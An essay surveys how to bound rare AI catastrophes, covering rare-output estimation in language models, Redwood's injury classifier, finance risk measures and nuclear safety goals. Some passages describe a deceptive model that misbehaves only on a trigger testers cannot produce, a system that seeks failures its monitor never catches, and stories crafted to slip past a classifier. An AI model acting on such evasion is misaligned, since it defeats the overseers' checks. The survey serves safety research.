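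Both methods lose information about how the network computed its values. In one counterexample, the first layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of the input and passes on both the input and the answer. The second layer calculates the function again and checks that the answers match. They always do, but a layer-by-layer estimate treats them as independent coin flips and gives a 50% probability that they match. Accurately estimating such probabilities is also at least NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works in every case. The Alignment Research Center hopes for something weaker, an estimate that uses all the information that went into producing the AI and so would detect a deliberate plan to do harm.

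### Estimates since 2024

The first experiments used a much simpler event. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often small language models would rank a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. They measured token probabilities using about 4.3 billion runs per type of input, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method had only 65,536 runs to estimate those probabilities.

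The best methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution where the event is more common and then corrects for the change. If an input is 1,000 times more common in the altered distribution, it counts for one thousandth as much. Methods that extrapolated from activations came second but still beat plain sampling. The Alignment Research Center had proposed this kind of extrapolation.

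Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find examples of the event. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a code that nobody can feasibly reverse. Finding an input that produces a particular code would be hopeless, but that code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same models and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. For a safety check, that is about the worst error possible. Their own method uses a graded score, the gap between the target token's score and that of its strongest competitor. It splits the rare event into a series of less demanding levels, L₁ to L_K, where the last level is the event itself:

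P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_K₋₁).

An event with a probability of 1 in a million can be split into six steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10, which is common enough to sample. The method therefore needs a graded score to find the event, even though the event itself is yes-or-no.

When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method usually did best. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking a limit on catastrophe would probably prefer overestimates to underestimates.

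Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have since estimated the probability of a rare event without sampling, though only in simple, wide networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) defined the event as an output value above 3. Using about as much computation as 5,700 ordinary samples, their method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. For probabilities this small, plain sampling with the same amount of computation does worse than always guessing zero. The method's guarantees don't cover trained networks, whose weights are far from random. Wu and colleagues hope that an extended version could be used to train models to avoid a dangerous event that never came up in training.

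Work on full-sized responses has relied on sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. They then made a deliberately unsafe version of each model by shifting its activations, sampled from that version, and corrected for the difference. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

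In these tests, an AI judge gave each answer a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and Angell and colleagues counted answers scoring 0.75 or higher as harmful. A different cut-off would have given different probabilities from the same answers.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that still works well when the threshold changes. It pauses a batch of half-written answers at intervals, copies the rare ones that seem to be heading towards the event, drops some of the common ones, and adjusts the weights so that the total probability stays the same. The original model still generates every word, so the same samples give an unbiased estimate for the new event after the threshold moves. This is useful when people disagree about where the threshold belongs, or want to limit the probability of each of several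 levels of severity.

An unbiased estimate is right on average but can be far too low in a single run. Dalrymple and colleagues want a stronger guarantee. On their 0-to-10 scale of verifiers, strong guarantees begin at level 8, where a verifier can calculate, after a finite run, how much it has left uncovered.

### The injury classifier

Before most of this work, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to reach very high reliability on a small task. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model that continues stories and a classifier that blocks any continuation in which someone gets hurt. The reference event, or "catastrophe", was a new injury to a person or animal at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted.

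The classifier blocked any continuation it rated as having more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. This rejected around a quarter of the harmless continuations, but readers found the remaining ones about as good as unfiltered text. Of 100,033 new examples, 2,447 contained injuries, and each of four versions of the classifier missed two or three of these. Adversarial training made no measurable difference on this test. The 100,000 labelled examples were too few to show which version was best, and Ziegler and colleagues call for better ways to measure very low failure rates.

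The classifier did worse against people trying to fool it. Adversarial training doubled the average time that contractors with a special editing tool needed to find a failure, but only from 13 minutes to 26. After publication, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes on a story in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier assigned a 0.10% probability of injury and would have allowed the story.

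Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published later in 2022, attributes the project's problems partly to how it used its definition of injury. Contractors had to write text that met the definition and got the lowest possible score from the classifier. A hint that someone's throat had been cut the day before counted as much as an explicit killing, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier got little training on the worst ones. Redwood Research concluded that it should have rewarded the most extreme examples. Even a project that aimed to prevent every event above a threshold therefore needed a measure of severity to train its classifier well.

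The retrospective also recommends a narrower definition of failure. Under the original definition, a classifier could fail just because it didn't understand the story. If only vividly described injuries counted, and the system under test wrote the text itself, a weak model would almost never fail, and failures would come from models able to avoid them. This would be closer to the catastrophes Redwood Research worries about, which take skill, such as an AI hacking its own data centre.

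### Conditions on the result

A clean test record is informative only if the tests resemble later use. Human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, and then a million safe miles would no longer support the same estimate of the failure rate. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT went through months of testing before release, yet users got around its safety measures within a day. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no intent to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude.

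Even if the kinds of input stay the same, a rare behaviour will occur more often as the number of queries grows. Liu and colleagues report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times daily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a way to predict this growth from a small set of test queries, but the method also depends on those queries resembling later ones.

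A deceptive system could make the difference between testing and use arbitrarily large by misbehaving only when it receives an input that testers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it predicts someone will solve in a few years. Testers would miss this trigger even if they chose a very broad distribution of inputs to try to include every possible one.

A formal proof doesn't depend on representative trials, but it needs a world model that defines the event. A model that contains only the positions of cars can support a proof that they won't collide, but not a proof about deaths in a power cut. The guarantee also weakens as the number of steps grows. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one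 in a million per step, the guaranteed probability of safety after a million steps is about 37%.

For a general-purpose AI, a learned detector will probably have to define the event, and nobody yet knows how to build a reliable one. The Alignment Research Center's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI examine the stronger one's suggestions. The weaker AI would get more time, could question the stronger one and run experiments, and would flag anything it didn't understand.

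A detector that misses some catastrophes can still be useful, because testers who know its miss rate can correct for it. If the detector catches half of all catastrophes, the true probability is twice the measured one. The correction fails for a kind of catastrophe that the detector never catches, and a clever system might look for that kind.

A detector can also raise too many false alarms. If real catastrophes occur once in a million outputs and the detector wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, about 999 of every 1,000 alarms are false. A deceptive system and a harmless one would then trigger alarms at almost the same rate. The Alignment Research Center hopes to examine the stronger AI's internal workings to distinguish actions that look harmless because they are harmless from actions the AI chose because they would look harmless.

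Using the detector in training makes its output an optimisation target. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy for harm can match people's judgement in normal situations but diverge from it once a system optimises against the proxy. A yes-or-no output doesn't prevent this, since the system only has to make the detector give one wrong answer.

People disagree about what counts as harm. Redwood Research's labellers disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary story continuations but on 10.2% of adversarial ones. With that much disagreement, claiming a failure rate of one in a million on adversarial cases is meaningless.

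One remedy is to define the event broadly and count every doubtful case. If the broad event has a probability below one in a million, so does every narrower event inside it, and people who draw the line differently can all accept the result. But a broad event also happens more often by accident, so a useful system may be unable to meet the limit. For detecting deception, Wu and Hilton instead recommend a definition of catastrophe so demanding that a model could never trigger it by accident. A definition that works well for showing that a system meets a limit will usually be a poor choice for detecting deception, and vice versa.

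## What a threshold leaves out

A developer might prove that the chance of its system killing 50 or more people in a year is below one in a million. The proof would not show whether a catastrophe that did occur would kill 60 people or 6 million. The best-documented case for measuring the size of losses comes from finance, where international bank rules had a similar gap from 1996 and regulators decided to close it after the financial crisis of 2007–09.

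### Value at risk and expected shortfall

The old bank rules relied on value at risk, the smallest amount that losses have no more than a chosen probability of exceeding. If a bank's 95% value at risk is $20 million, it has at most a 5% chance of losing more than that over the period measured. A threshold test instead fixes an amount t and measures the probability that the loss L is at least that large. Apart from losses of exactly t, requiring P(L ≥ t) ≤ 5% is the same as requiring a 95% value at risk of no more than t, so most criticisms of one also apply to the other.

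The market risk rules published by the Bank for International Settlements define expected shortfall as the average of all potential losses beyond the value at risk. A bank that sells insurance against a rare event might have a 0.5% chance of losing $1 billion and otherwise lose nothing. Its 99% value at risk is zero, because the chance of a loss is below 1%. Its 99% expected shortfall is $500 million, because the bank loses $1 billion in half of the worst 1% of cases. If the possible loss rises to $10 billion, the expected shortfall rises to $5 billion, but the value at risk is still zero.

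The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, came to see this as a weakness. According to its *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019), value at risk "fundamentally ignored" losses with a probability below 1%, which gave banks a reason to hold positions that were safe in normal times but very dangerous in rare ones. In 2009 the Committee had added a second value-at-risk requirement based on stressed market conditions, but it also ignored these losses. The Committee then proposed moving to expected shortfall (Basel Committee, 2012) and later adopted the change (Basel Committee, 2016).

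### Adding systems together

Academics had objected to value at risk long before the crisis. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) set out four properties that a measure of risk should have. Doubling every position should double the risk. A portfolio that never does worse than another should not count as riskier. Adding a sum of cash should reduce the risk by that sum. The risk of two portfolios together should be no greater than the sum of their separate risks. Value at risk has the first three properties but not the last.

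Two AI systems can each meet a risk threshold but exceed it together. Suppose each has a 4% chance per year of losing $100 million and otherwise loses nothing, and a regulator allows at most a 5% chance per year of such a loss. Each system passes, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one loss in a year is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so the pair fails.

| | Chance of a loss of $100 million or more | 95% value at risk | 95% expected shortfall |
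|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 4% | $0 | $80 million |
| Two independent systems | 7.84% | $100 million | $103 million |
| Two systems that always fail together | 4% | $0 | $160 million |

The last row shows a more worrying problem than the failure of addition. If both systems share a flaw and always fail at the same time, the pair passes the 5% limit again, even though every failure now costs $200 million. The shared flaw therefore counts as an improvement under the threshold test. Expected shortfall rises by more than half, which seems right. According to the Basel Committee's 2019 note, banks had also assumed in their models that losses in different markets would partly offset one another, as they had in the past, but this effect disappeared in the crisis.

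A regulator can limit the chance that any of several systems fails by dividing the permitted probability among them. If each of two systems has to stay below 2.5%, the chance that at least one fails can't exceed 5%, whether or not they are independent. This works well for reference events, such as a model escaping its developer's control, but not for a threshold on total harm. Two systems that each kill 30 people every year both have zero probability of reaching a threshold of 50 deaths a year, but together they kill 60. Dividing up the probability doesn't prevent this, because neither system uses any of its share. Expected losses always add up exactly, here to 60 deaths a year.

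### Heavy tails

How much a threshold leaves out depends on how quickly larger catastrophes become less likely. A common model for disasters is the power law. Let p be the probability of reaching the threshold t, and suppose that for every x above t

P(L ≥ x) = p(t/x)^α.

The exponent α, called the tail index, sets the rate of decline. With α = 2, a catastrophe ten times as large is 100 times less likely. With α = 1, it is only ten times less likely. If α is above 1, the average harm in a catastrophe is

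E[L | L ≥ t] = tα/(α − 1),

and if α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. Nothing can kill infinitely many people, so a realistic calculation needs a cap. In the last column below, every outcome above 8 billion deaths counts as 8 billion.

| α | P(L ≥ 50) | Mean deaths per catastrophe, no cap | Mean deaths per catastrophe, capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | p | 100 | 100 |
| 1.1 | p | 550 | 474 |
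| 1 | p | infinite | 995 |
| 0.5 | p | infinite | 1.26 million |

The exceedance probability is p in every row, so a threshold test can't tell these cases apart.

Leaving out magnitude would matter much less if losses followed a thin-tailed distribution such as the normal bell curve. If a normally distributed loss has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing some threshold, the average loss beyond it is less than 10% above the threshold, so anyone who knows the threshold was crossed has a good idea of the damage. Under a power law, the damage is hard to estimate from this fact alone, however high the threshold is. With α = 1.1 and no cap, the average loss beyond a threshold t is 11 times t, whether t is 50 deaths or 50,000.

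Heavy tails also make the average very hard to estimate. With α = 1 and the cap, only one catastrophe in 20,000 kills a million people or more, but these account for half of the average of 995 deaths. A researcher with records of 1,000 catastrophes would probably have none that large, and would badly underestimate the average. There is no long record of AI catastrophes, so any value of α for them is a guess or comes from other kinds of disaster.

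For losses that vary smoothly, the seriousness of the addition problem also depends on the tail index, α. If two independent losses follow the same power law, a very large total nearly always comes from just one of them, so the probability of exceeding a large amount roughly doubles. The value at risk at a fixed, very small probability then rises by a factor of about 2^(1/α). This factor is 1.4 for α = 2 and 1.9 for α = 1.1. Both are below 2, so far out in the tail the combined value at risk is less than the sum of the separate values, as Artzner and colleagues wanted. For α = 0.5 the factor is 4, and the combined value exceeds the sum. The problem therefore mostly affects all-or-nothing losses, like those of the two systems above, and losses with extremely heavy tails.

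### Taleb on yes-or-no forecasts

In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) argues that people constantly confuse the probability of an event with their exposure to it. One of his examples is a trader who says the market will probably go up but bets that it will go down. This is consistent because a fall, though less likely, could be large enough to make the bet worthwhile on average.

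The confusion is between two quantities that Taleb calls I₁ and I₂. When the payoff is harm itself, I₁ is the expected harm from outcomes beyond a threshold K, and I₂ is K multiplied by the probability of exceeding it. For thin tails, the ratio I₁/I₂ approaches 1 as K grows. For power laws, it approaches α/(α − 1), the factor used in the table above. In the "80/20" distribution, where a fifth of the people own four fifths of the wealth, α is about 1.16 and the ratio is more than 7.

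Taleb concludes that under heavy tails no "collapse" or "disaster" is typical, so a yes-or-no prediction of one is of little use. He compares such a prediction to health insurance that pays a fixed sum to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness. In 2007 the investment bank Morgan Stanley tried to protect itself against a collapse in property prices. According to Taleb, it set up its positions to gain from a mild decline and lose heavily from a large one, because it hadn't considered how much the size of a collapse could vary.

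Probability and exposure can even move in opposite directions. Taleb shows this with a lognormal distribution, which is skewed towards large values. Suppose an AI system's yearly losses average $50 million and the severity threshold is also $50 million. With a moderate spread (σ = 1), the chance of exceeding the threshold is 31%, and losses in the years that exceed it average $112 million. If the spread increases to σ = 4 and the overall average stays the same, the chance falls to 2.3%, but losses in those years average about $2.1 billion. A regulator who looked only at the chance of exceeding the threshold would think the system had become much safer.

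Estimating severity separately and multiplying it by the probability can also mislead if the severity estimate assumes normal conditions. Taleb criticises financial regulators for a method that values collateral (the property a lender can seize if a borrower fails to repay) as if times were normal. After the wave of foreclosures in 2007, most collateral was worth about a third of its expected value. An AI developer could make the same mistake by assuming that its emergency shutdown will work as well during a catastrophe as in a drill, even though the fault that starts the accident may also disable the shutdown.

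These arguments are strong against anyone who reads an exceedance probability as a measure of total risk. They are weaker against someone who uses it only as a limit, since a person who sets a limit of "less than one in a million" is not making a claim about average harm. Taleb also concedes that binary forecasts are not particularly prone to model error, while real-world payoffs are, and that the frequency of yes-or-no results stabilizes quickly even when the underlying variable has heavy tails. The payoffs he wants people to use are therefore harder to estimate than the probabilities.

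### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) formalized this difficulty as a theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. The paper is about global warming, but Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among a handful of other risks to which the argument might apply.

In the model, society's future consumption depends on a random growth rate. In the simplest case, the growth rate follows a bell curve with a known centre and an unknown spread, which people have to learn from a limited number of observations. Because the spread could be larger than it has looked so far, they have to average over many possible bell curves. The result is a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same as a bell curve in the middle but has power-law tails. The tails are heavy only because people are unsure of the spread, even though the true distribution is thin-tailed.

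An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people when they are poor. In Weitzman's model, its value grows exponentially as the growth rate falls, while the probability of such a fall shrinks only as a power law. The expected benefit of securing one more unit for the future is therefore infinite.

Weitzman makes the expected benefit finite by setting a minimum level of consumption. That minimum depends on a parameter λ, the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower probability of its own destruction. If λ is 100, society would give up about 1% of its consumption to lower that probability by a hundredth of a percentage point. The dismal theorem is that the expected benefit grows without limit as λ does, no matter how many observations people have made.

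In one of Weitzman's examples, λ is 1,000 and a catastrophe that ends life has a 0.5% probability, so society should be willing to give up 83% of its consumption to avoid it. With λ = 100, roughly in line with estimates for the life of a single person, the same formulas give 33%. The recommended sacrifice depends heavily on λ, and nobody knows its value even approximately.

The cap in the power-law table has a similar role. Someone who thinks extinction would also be a loss to everyone who would otherwise have lived might multiply the cap of 8 billion by a million. With α = 1, this raises the mean harm per catastrophe from 995 to about 1,690 deaths or their equivalent. With α = 0.5, it raises the mean from 1.26 million to 1.26 billion. How much a disagreement about future people changes the calculation therefore depends on α, which nobody can measure well.

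If expected loss depends mostly on the least knowable part of the distribution, a regulator might do better to limit only P(L ≥ 50). Weitzman would probably object, because he thinks ignorance about the tail is a reason for more caution. He criticises analysts who cut off the extreme tail because its probabilities are small and imprecise. But a severity threshold counts every outcome above t, including extinction, at its full probability. It ignores only the differences in size, so it doesn't cut off the tail in the sense he criticises.

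Uncertainty about the spread also affects the exceedance probability. Under a normal distribution, the chance of landing more than five standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. Under a Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which is roughly what a researcher would have after ten observations, the chance of landing more than five times the estimated spread above the average is about 1 in 3,700. The uncertainty makes the event nearly a thousand times more likely. That is a very large error when the limit is one in a million, but it is finite and shrinks as observations accumulate.

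Other economists have questioned how widely the theorem applies. Nordhaus (2010) wrote that it holds only under limited conditions on the structure of uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. Weitzman (2011) replied to critics that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to their particular mathematical form.

He worries less about asteroids than about the climate because astronomers know a good deal about orbits and past collisions. He also worries less about genetically modified crops escaping, because countless mutations have already gone through natural selection, which gives some reason to expect the new ones to be outcompeted. Advanced AI seems closer to the climate case because it has a short history and no well-understood principle limits the damage it could do.

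### Which forecasts can be scored

Expected loss is hard to estimate, so it would help to know whose estimates to trust, and that requires scoring forecasts against outcomes. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how easily scoring can favor the wrong forecaster. In a simulation of a volatile asset, a "statistician" who knew how the prices arose predicted the true mean each day, while a "pessimist" always predicted 0.05. The pessimist had the lower average absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, because absolute error rewards forecasts of the median and the statistician was forecasting the mean. On average squared error, the statistician did much better, 5.07 to 7.61.

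A quantity is elicitable if some scoring rule makes the true value the unique best forecast on average. The mean is elicitable, using squared error. So is an exceedance probability. If a forecaster gives a catastrophe probability x, the penalty is (1 − x)² if it happens and x² if it doesn't. When the true probability is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²,

which is lowest at x = p, so honesty is the best policy. Value at risk is elicitable too, under mild conditions.

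Gneiting showed that no scoring rule always makes the true expected shortfall the best forecast. Suppose expected shortfall is the average loss over the worst half of outcomes. One system always loses $2 million, and another has a 1/4 chance of losing $4 million and otherwise loses nothing. Both have an expected shortfall of $2 million. If a coin toss decides which system runs, the chances are 1/8 for a loss of $4 million, 1/2 for $2 million and 3/8 for nothing, so the expected shortfall is $2.5 million. But a scoring rule that made $2 million the best forecast for each system would also make it the best forecast for the coin toss, because any forecast's expected score there is the average of its expected scores for the two systems.

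*On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) explains that nobody can find the best of several competing forecasts of expected shortfall by comparing their errors, whatever scoring rule they use. *What is the best risk measure in practice* (2013) treats this as a potential drawback of expected shortfall, to weigh against the advantage that expected shortfall responds to the severity of extreme losses.

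Fissler and Ziegel got around this problem in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) by proving that expected shortfall and value at risk are elicitable as a pair under mild conditions. A forecaster who reports both numbers can therefore receive a meaningful score. In the coin example, the two systems have the same expected shortfall but different values at risk, $2 million and zero, so the forecasts now differ and the contradiction disappears. *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (2024) extends the approach to other measures of the tail. The lack of a scoring rule is no longer a good reason to reject expected shortfall.

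Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no scoring rule can elicit the tail index, and that adding a few other quantities to the forecast doesn't help, at least if those quantities are reasonably well-behaved. Even if forecasters report their whole probability distribution, arbitrarily large differences in the tail can go undetected. For example, suppose a distribution with α = 2 is mixed with one with α = 1 at a weight of one in a billion. Far enough out, the heavier tail dominates, so the tail index of the mixture is 1. Yet the mixture and the original are nearly identical everywhere that data are likely to fall, and their average scores are nearly identical too. No record of forecasts can therefore show who is right about the tail index, even though it makes the difference between 100 deaths per catastrophe and 995.

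Elicitability is only a minimum requirement. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in a million for each AI system and another puts it at one in 10,000. The scoring rule is sound, but by the 3/n bound, ruling out the second figure with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 system-years without a catastrophe. For rare catastrophes, the practical advantage of thresholds is much smaller than the theory suggests, although forecasters can build a record on smaller, more frequent incidents.

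### Incentives beyond the threshold

Under a threshold rule, a developer gains nothing by making an outcome past the threshold less bad. Suppose an AI system, like system B at the start, has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 6 million people, and its developer can afford only one of two safety measures. An emergency shutdown would limit the deaths to 6,000, while better testing would make the accident 10% less likely.

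| | P(L ≥ 50) in a year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| No measure | 1 in 10,000 | 600 |
| Emergency shutdown | 1 in 10,000 | 0.6 |
| Better testing | 0.9 in 10,000 | 540 |

A developer that only wants to meet a limit on P(L ≥ 50) will choose the testing and leave out the shutdown. The same problem continues during an accident, as it did for the agent that had already broken one vase. Once 50 people have died, a fixed fine for 50 or more deaths gives the developer no reason to spend money on saving anyone else.

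The Basel Committee listed this kind of incentive among the weaknesses of value at risk, but it was writing about banks. A bank can earn money directly by taking on the risk of rare, large losses, for instance by selling insurance against them. Nobody pays an AI developer to take on the risk of a catastrophe, but the developer can still save money by leaving out safeguards that only matter once things have gone badly wrong. The incentive is therefore probably weaker for AI developers, but not absent. Concern for the victims and for the company's reputation also counteracts it.

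Charging developers in proportion to harm would restore the incentive only until they ran out of money. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has to pay $10 million per death. It runs out of money at 10,000 deaths, and beyond that liability after the event gives it no incentive to prevent further deaths. In the example, the shutdown would prevent 99.9% of the expected deaths but reduce the developer's expected payment by only 40%, from $10 million a year to $6 million.

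A limit on expected loss that applies before deployment avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay. But it gives developers a reason to be optimistic about the tail. By assuming α = 2 instead of α = 1.1, a developer could reduce its estimated deaths per catastrophe from 550 to 100, and Brehmer and Strokorb's result means that nobody could detect this choice from a score. A regulator using expected loss would therefore have to set the tail index and the cap for every developer, with as little evidence as anyone else has.

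## Reference events in nuclear power, aviation and insurance

Nuclear regulators have had to set limits on disasters whose death tolls they couldn't confidently estimate. They did this mainly by limiting the frequency of events earlier in an accident, above all damage to the reactor core. Aviation regulators and some insurers also use such reference events. All three fields have decades of experience with them, including some expensive failures.

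### The maximum credible accident

The first US nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), initially asked designers to list the accidents they found credible and show that the plant could cope with each one, rather than to estimate core damage frequencies. The worst of these was the maximum credible accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which replaced the AEC in the 1970s, defines it as the accident that would expose the public to at least as much radiation as any other credible accident in the plant's lifetime. Analysts generally assumed that much of the core would melt but the containment building around it would hold.

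The approach set its threshold by likelihood, not harm, and ignored any event less likely than that, however severe. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, explains that a loss of outside electricity counted as credible and a meteor strike did not. But engineers used judgement to decide what was credible, since nobody could calculate the probabilities.

In 1957 the AEC study WASH-740 examined an accident in which both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. It estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage (Wellock 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). The AEC polled experts, who put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year, but the agency admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. For an update in the 1960s, it obtained two more estimates. One put a major accident at no more than once in 500 years of operation,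 and the other put the probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The AEC never published the update.

In 1966, experts reviewing two large reactors realised that a melting core might breach the containment, a possibility they nicknamed the China syndrome. The maximum credible accident had seemed tolerable only because the containment was supposed to hold. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later wrote that the industry now had to argue that a severe accident was possible but extremely unlikely, which meant it had to estimate probabilities.

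### Getting the probabilities

The AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer, to estimate the probabilities and consequences of major accidents. His team used fault trees to combine the failure rates of individual components, and the NRC published the result, WASH-1400, in 1975. Reviewers found that the report understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary.

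Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, coolant leaked out and part of the core melted. WASH-1400's overall probabilities were doubtful, but it had identified this danger, which the old method neglected. It had found that small leaks posed more risk than people had thought, and that the large pipe breaks that had dominated the list of credible accidents posed less.

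Probabilistic analysis can also be wrong by many orders of magnitude. General Electric claimed that the chance of a routine disturbance coinciding with a failure of the emergency shutdown was below 1 in 400 trillion. Experts in three countries put it between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, accused the company of using "fake probabilities". Redundant parts can fail together from a common cause, and a manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

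During this dispute, AEC staff adopted an informal goal of no more than one major accident per million reactor-years, and no more than one per ten million from any single scenario. Wellock notes that nobody could verify such numbers. By the 3/n rule, confirming the main goal would take 3 million reactor-years without a major accident, and the world's power reactors have accumulated only about 20,000. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* criticizes probabilistic analysis for predicting accidents poorly and underestimating cascading failures.

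Core damage has happened often enough to roughly check its frequency against regulatory limits. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima together had five badly damaged cores, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. That rate is higher than most regulators now allow, though it combines old and new designs.

### From core damage to deaths

In 1982 the NRC proposed that the chance of a large-scale core melt should normally be below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) says the agency proposed this limit because estimates of accident risk, especially of the consequences, were very uncertain. To calculate deaths, analysts have to model how radioactive material escapes, where the wind takes it and how quickly people leave, none of which is needed for a limit on core damage.

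The NRC's 1986 policy still includes two objectives based on deaths among people living near a plant. Their risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents, and their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of their cancer risk from other causes. Regulators usually convert these objectives into annual risks of 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for fatal cancer.

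For everyday decisions, the NRC uses two reference events instead. Core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release, one that escapes before people nearby can evacuate, less than once in 100,000. The link to prompt deaths is a chain of probabilities:

P(death) = P(core damage) × P(large early release | core damage) × P(death | large early release).

The two limits give a first factor of 1 in 10,000 and a second of 1 in 10. The NRC's staff chose the release limit so that plants would meet the prompt-death objective, which implies a third factor of about 1 in 20 for an average person living within a mile. The product of the three factors is 1 in 2 million. An engineer can work on the first factor without calculating the third only because someone else has already estimated the third.

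Other countries use similar numbers, according to a survey of regulators and technical safety organisations reported in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026). The figures below are maximum frequencies per reactor-year. A terabecquerel (TBq) is a unit of radioactivity.

| Country | Core damage | Large release | What counts as large |
|---|---|---|---|
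| United States | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Early, with possible prompt health effects |
| Japan | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 100 TBq of caesium-137 |
| Canada, new plants | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | Over 100 TBq of caesium-137, or long-term relocation |
| Finland, new plants | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 100 TBq of caesium-137 |
| Hungary, new plants | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | Defined in words |

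Finland's and Hungary's figures are binding limits and the rest are objectives. Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numbers.

### Where the nuclear limits fell short

The NRC ran into the problem shown in the table's last column when it tried to define a large release. In its 1986 policy, it suggested limiting the frequency of large releases to one in a million per reactor-year, but it didn't define "large". In 1989 its staff proposed counting any release that could cause an early death off the site, but the commissioners wanted a definition that didn't depend on where the plant was. By 1993 the staff had concluded that any definition, combined with that frequency, would make the policy several orders of magnitude stricter than its objectives for deaths, and the NRC gave up on defining the term.

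The NRC has no goal for land contamination, although its staff acknowledged after Chernobyl that contamination could be a major harm to society. In 2000 the staff advised against adding a goal because the tools for predicting contamination were too weak. The question came up again after Fukushima, and in 2013 the commissioners chose only to update the cost-benefit guidance. The limit on core damage still reduces the risk to land, because preventing core damage prevents the contamination it would cause. An advantage of using a reference event is therefore that it can protect people from harms that nobody has managed to estimate.

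Limiting the frequency of a reference event, such as reactor core damage, protects against a harm only if the harm cannot occur without that event. Spent fuel in a storage pool can overheat and release radiation while the core is undamaged. Some countries therefore limit the frequency of fuel damage, which covers fuel in both the core and the pool.

Fukushima exposed a gap in regulators' limits, most of which applied to individual reactors. One tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the same site. Gordon and colleagues report growing interest in limits for whole sites, perhaps based on the consequences for the public.

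Core damage is also a poor measure of severity. The accident at Three Mile Island exposed the public to no significant dose of radiation, while Chernobyl contaminated large areas of Europe. Severity also depends on how many people live nearby, but the NRC's objectives concern the average risk to an individual, so a plant could meet them equally well beside a village or a city. Britain and the Netherlands are unusual in also limiting the risk of accidents that kill many people.

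Finally, a reference event can stop making sense when the technology changes. The fuel in a molten-salt reactor is already liquid, so "core melt" is not a useful warning. Part 53, a new US licensing route for advanced reactors, took effect in April 2026. Its provision on accidents beyond the design basis, *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2026), calls for "comprehensive risk metrics" that the NRC finds acceptable, but does not mention core damage or give a number. According to Gordon and colleagues, the new approach uses measures of consequences to the public. For new kinds of reactor, the United States is therefore returning to the estimates that the core damage limit had let it avoid.

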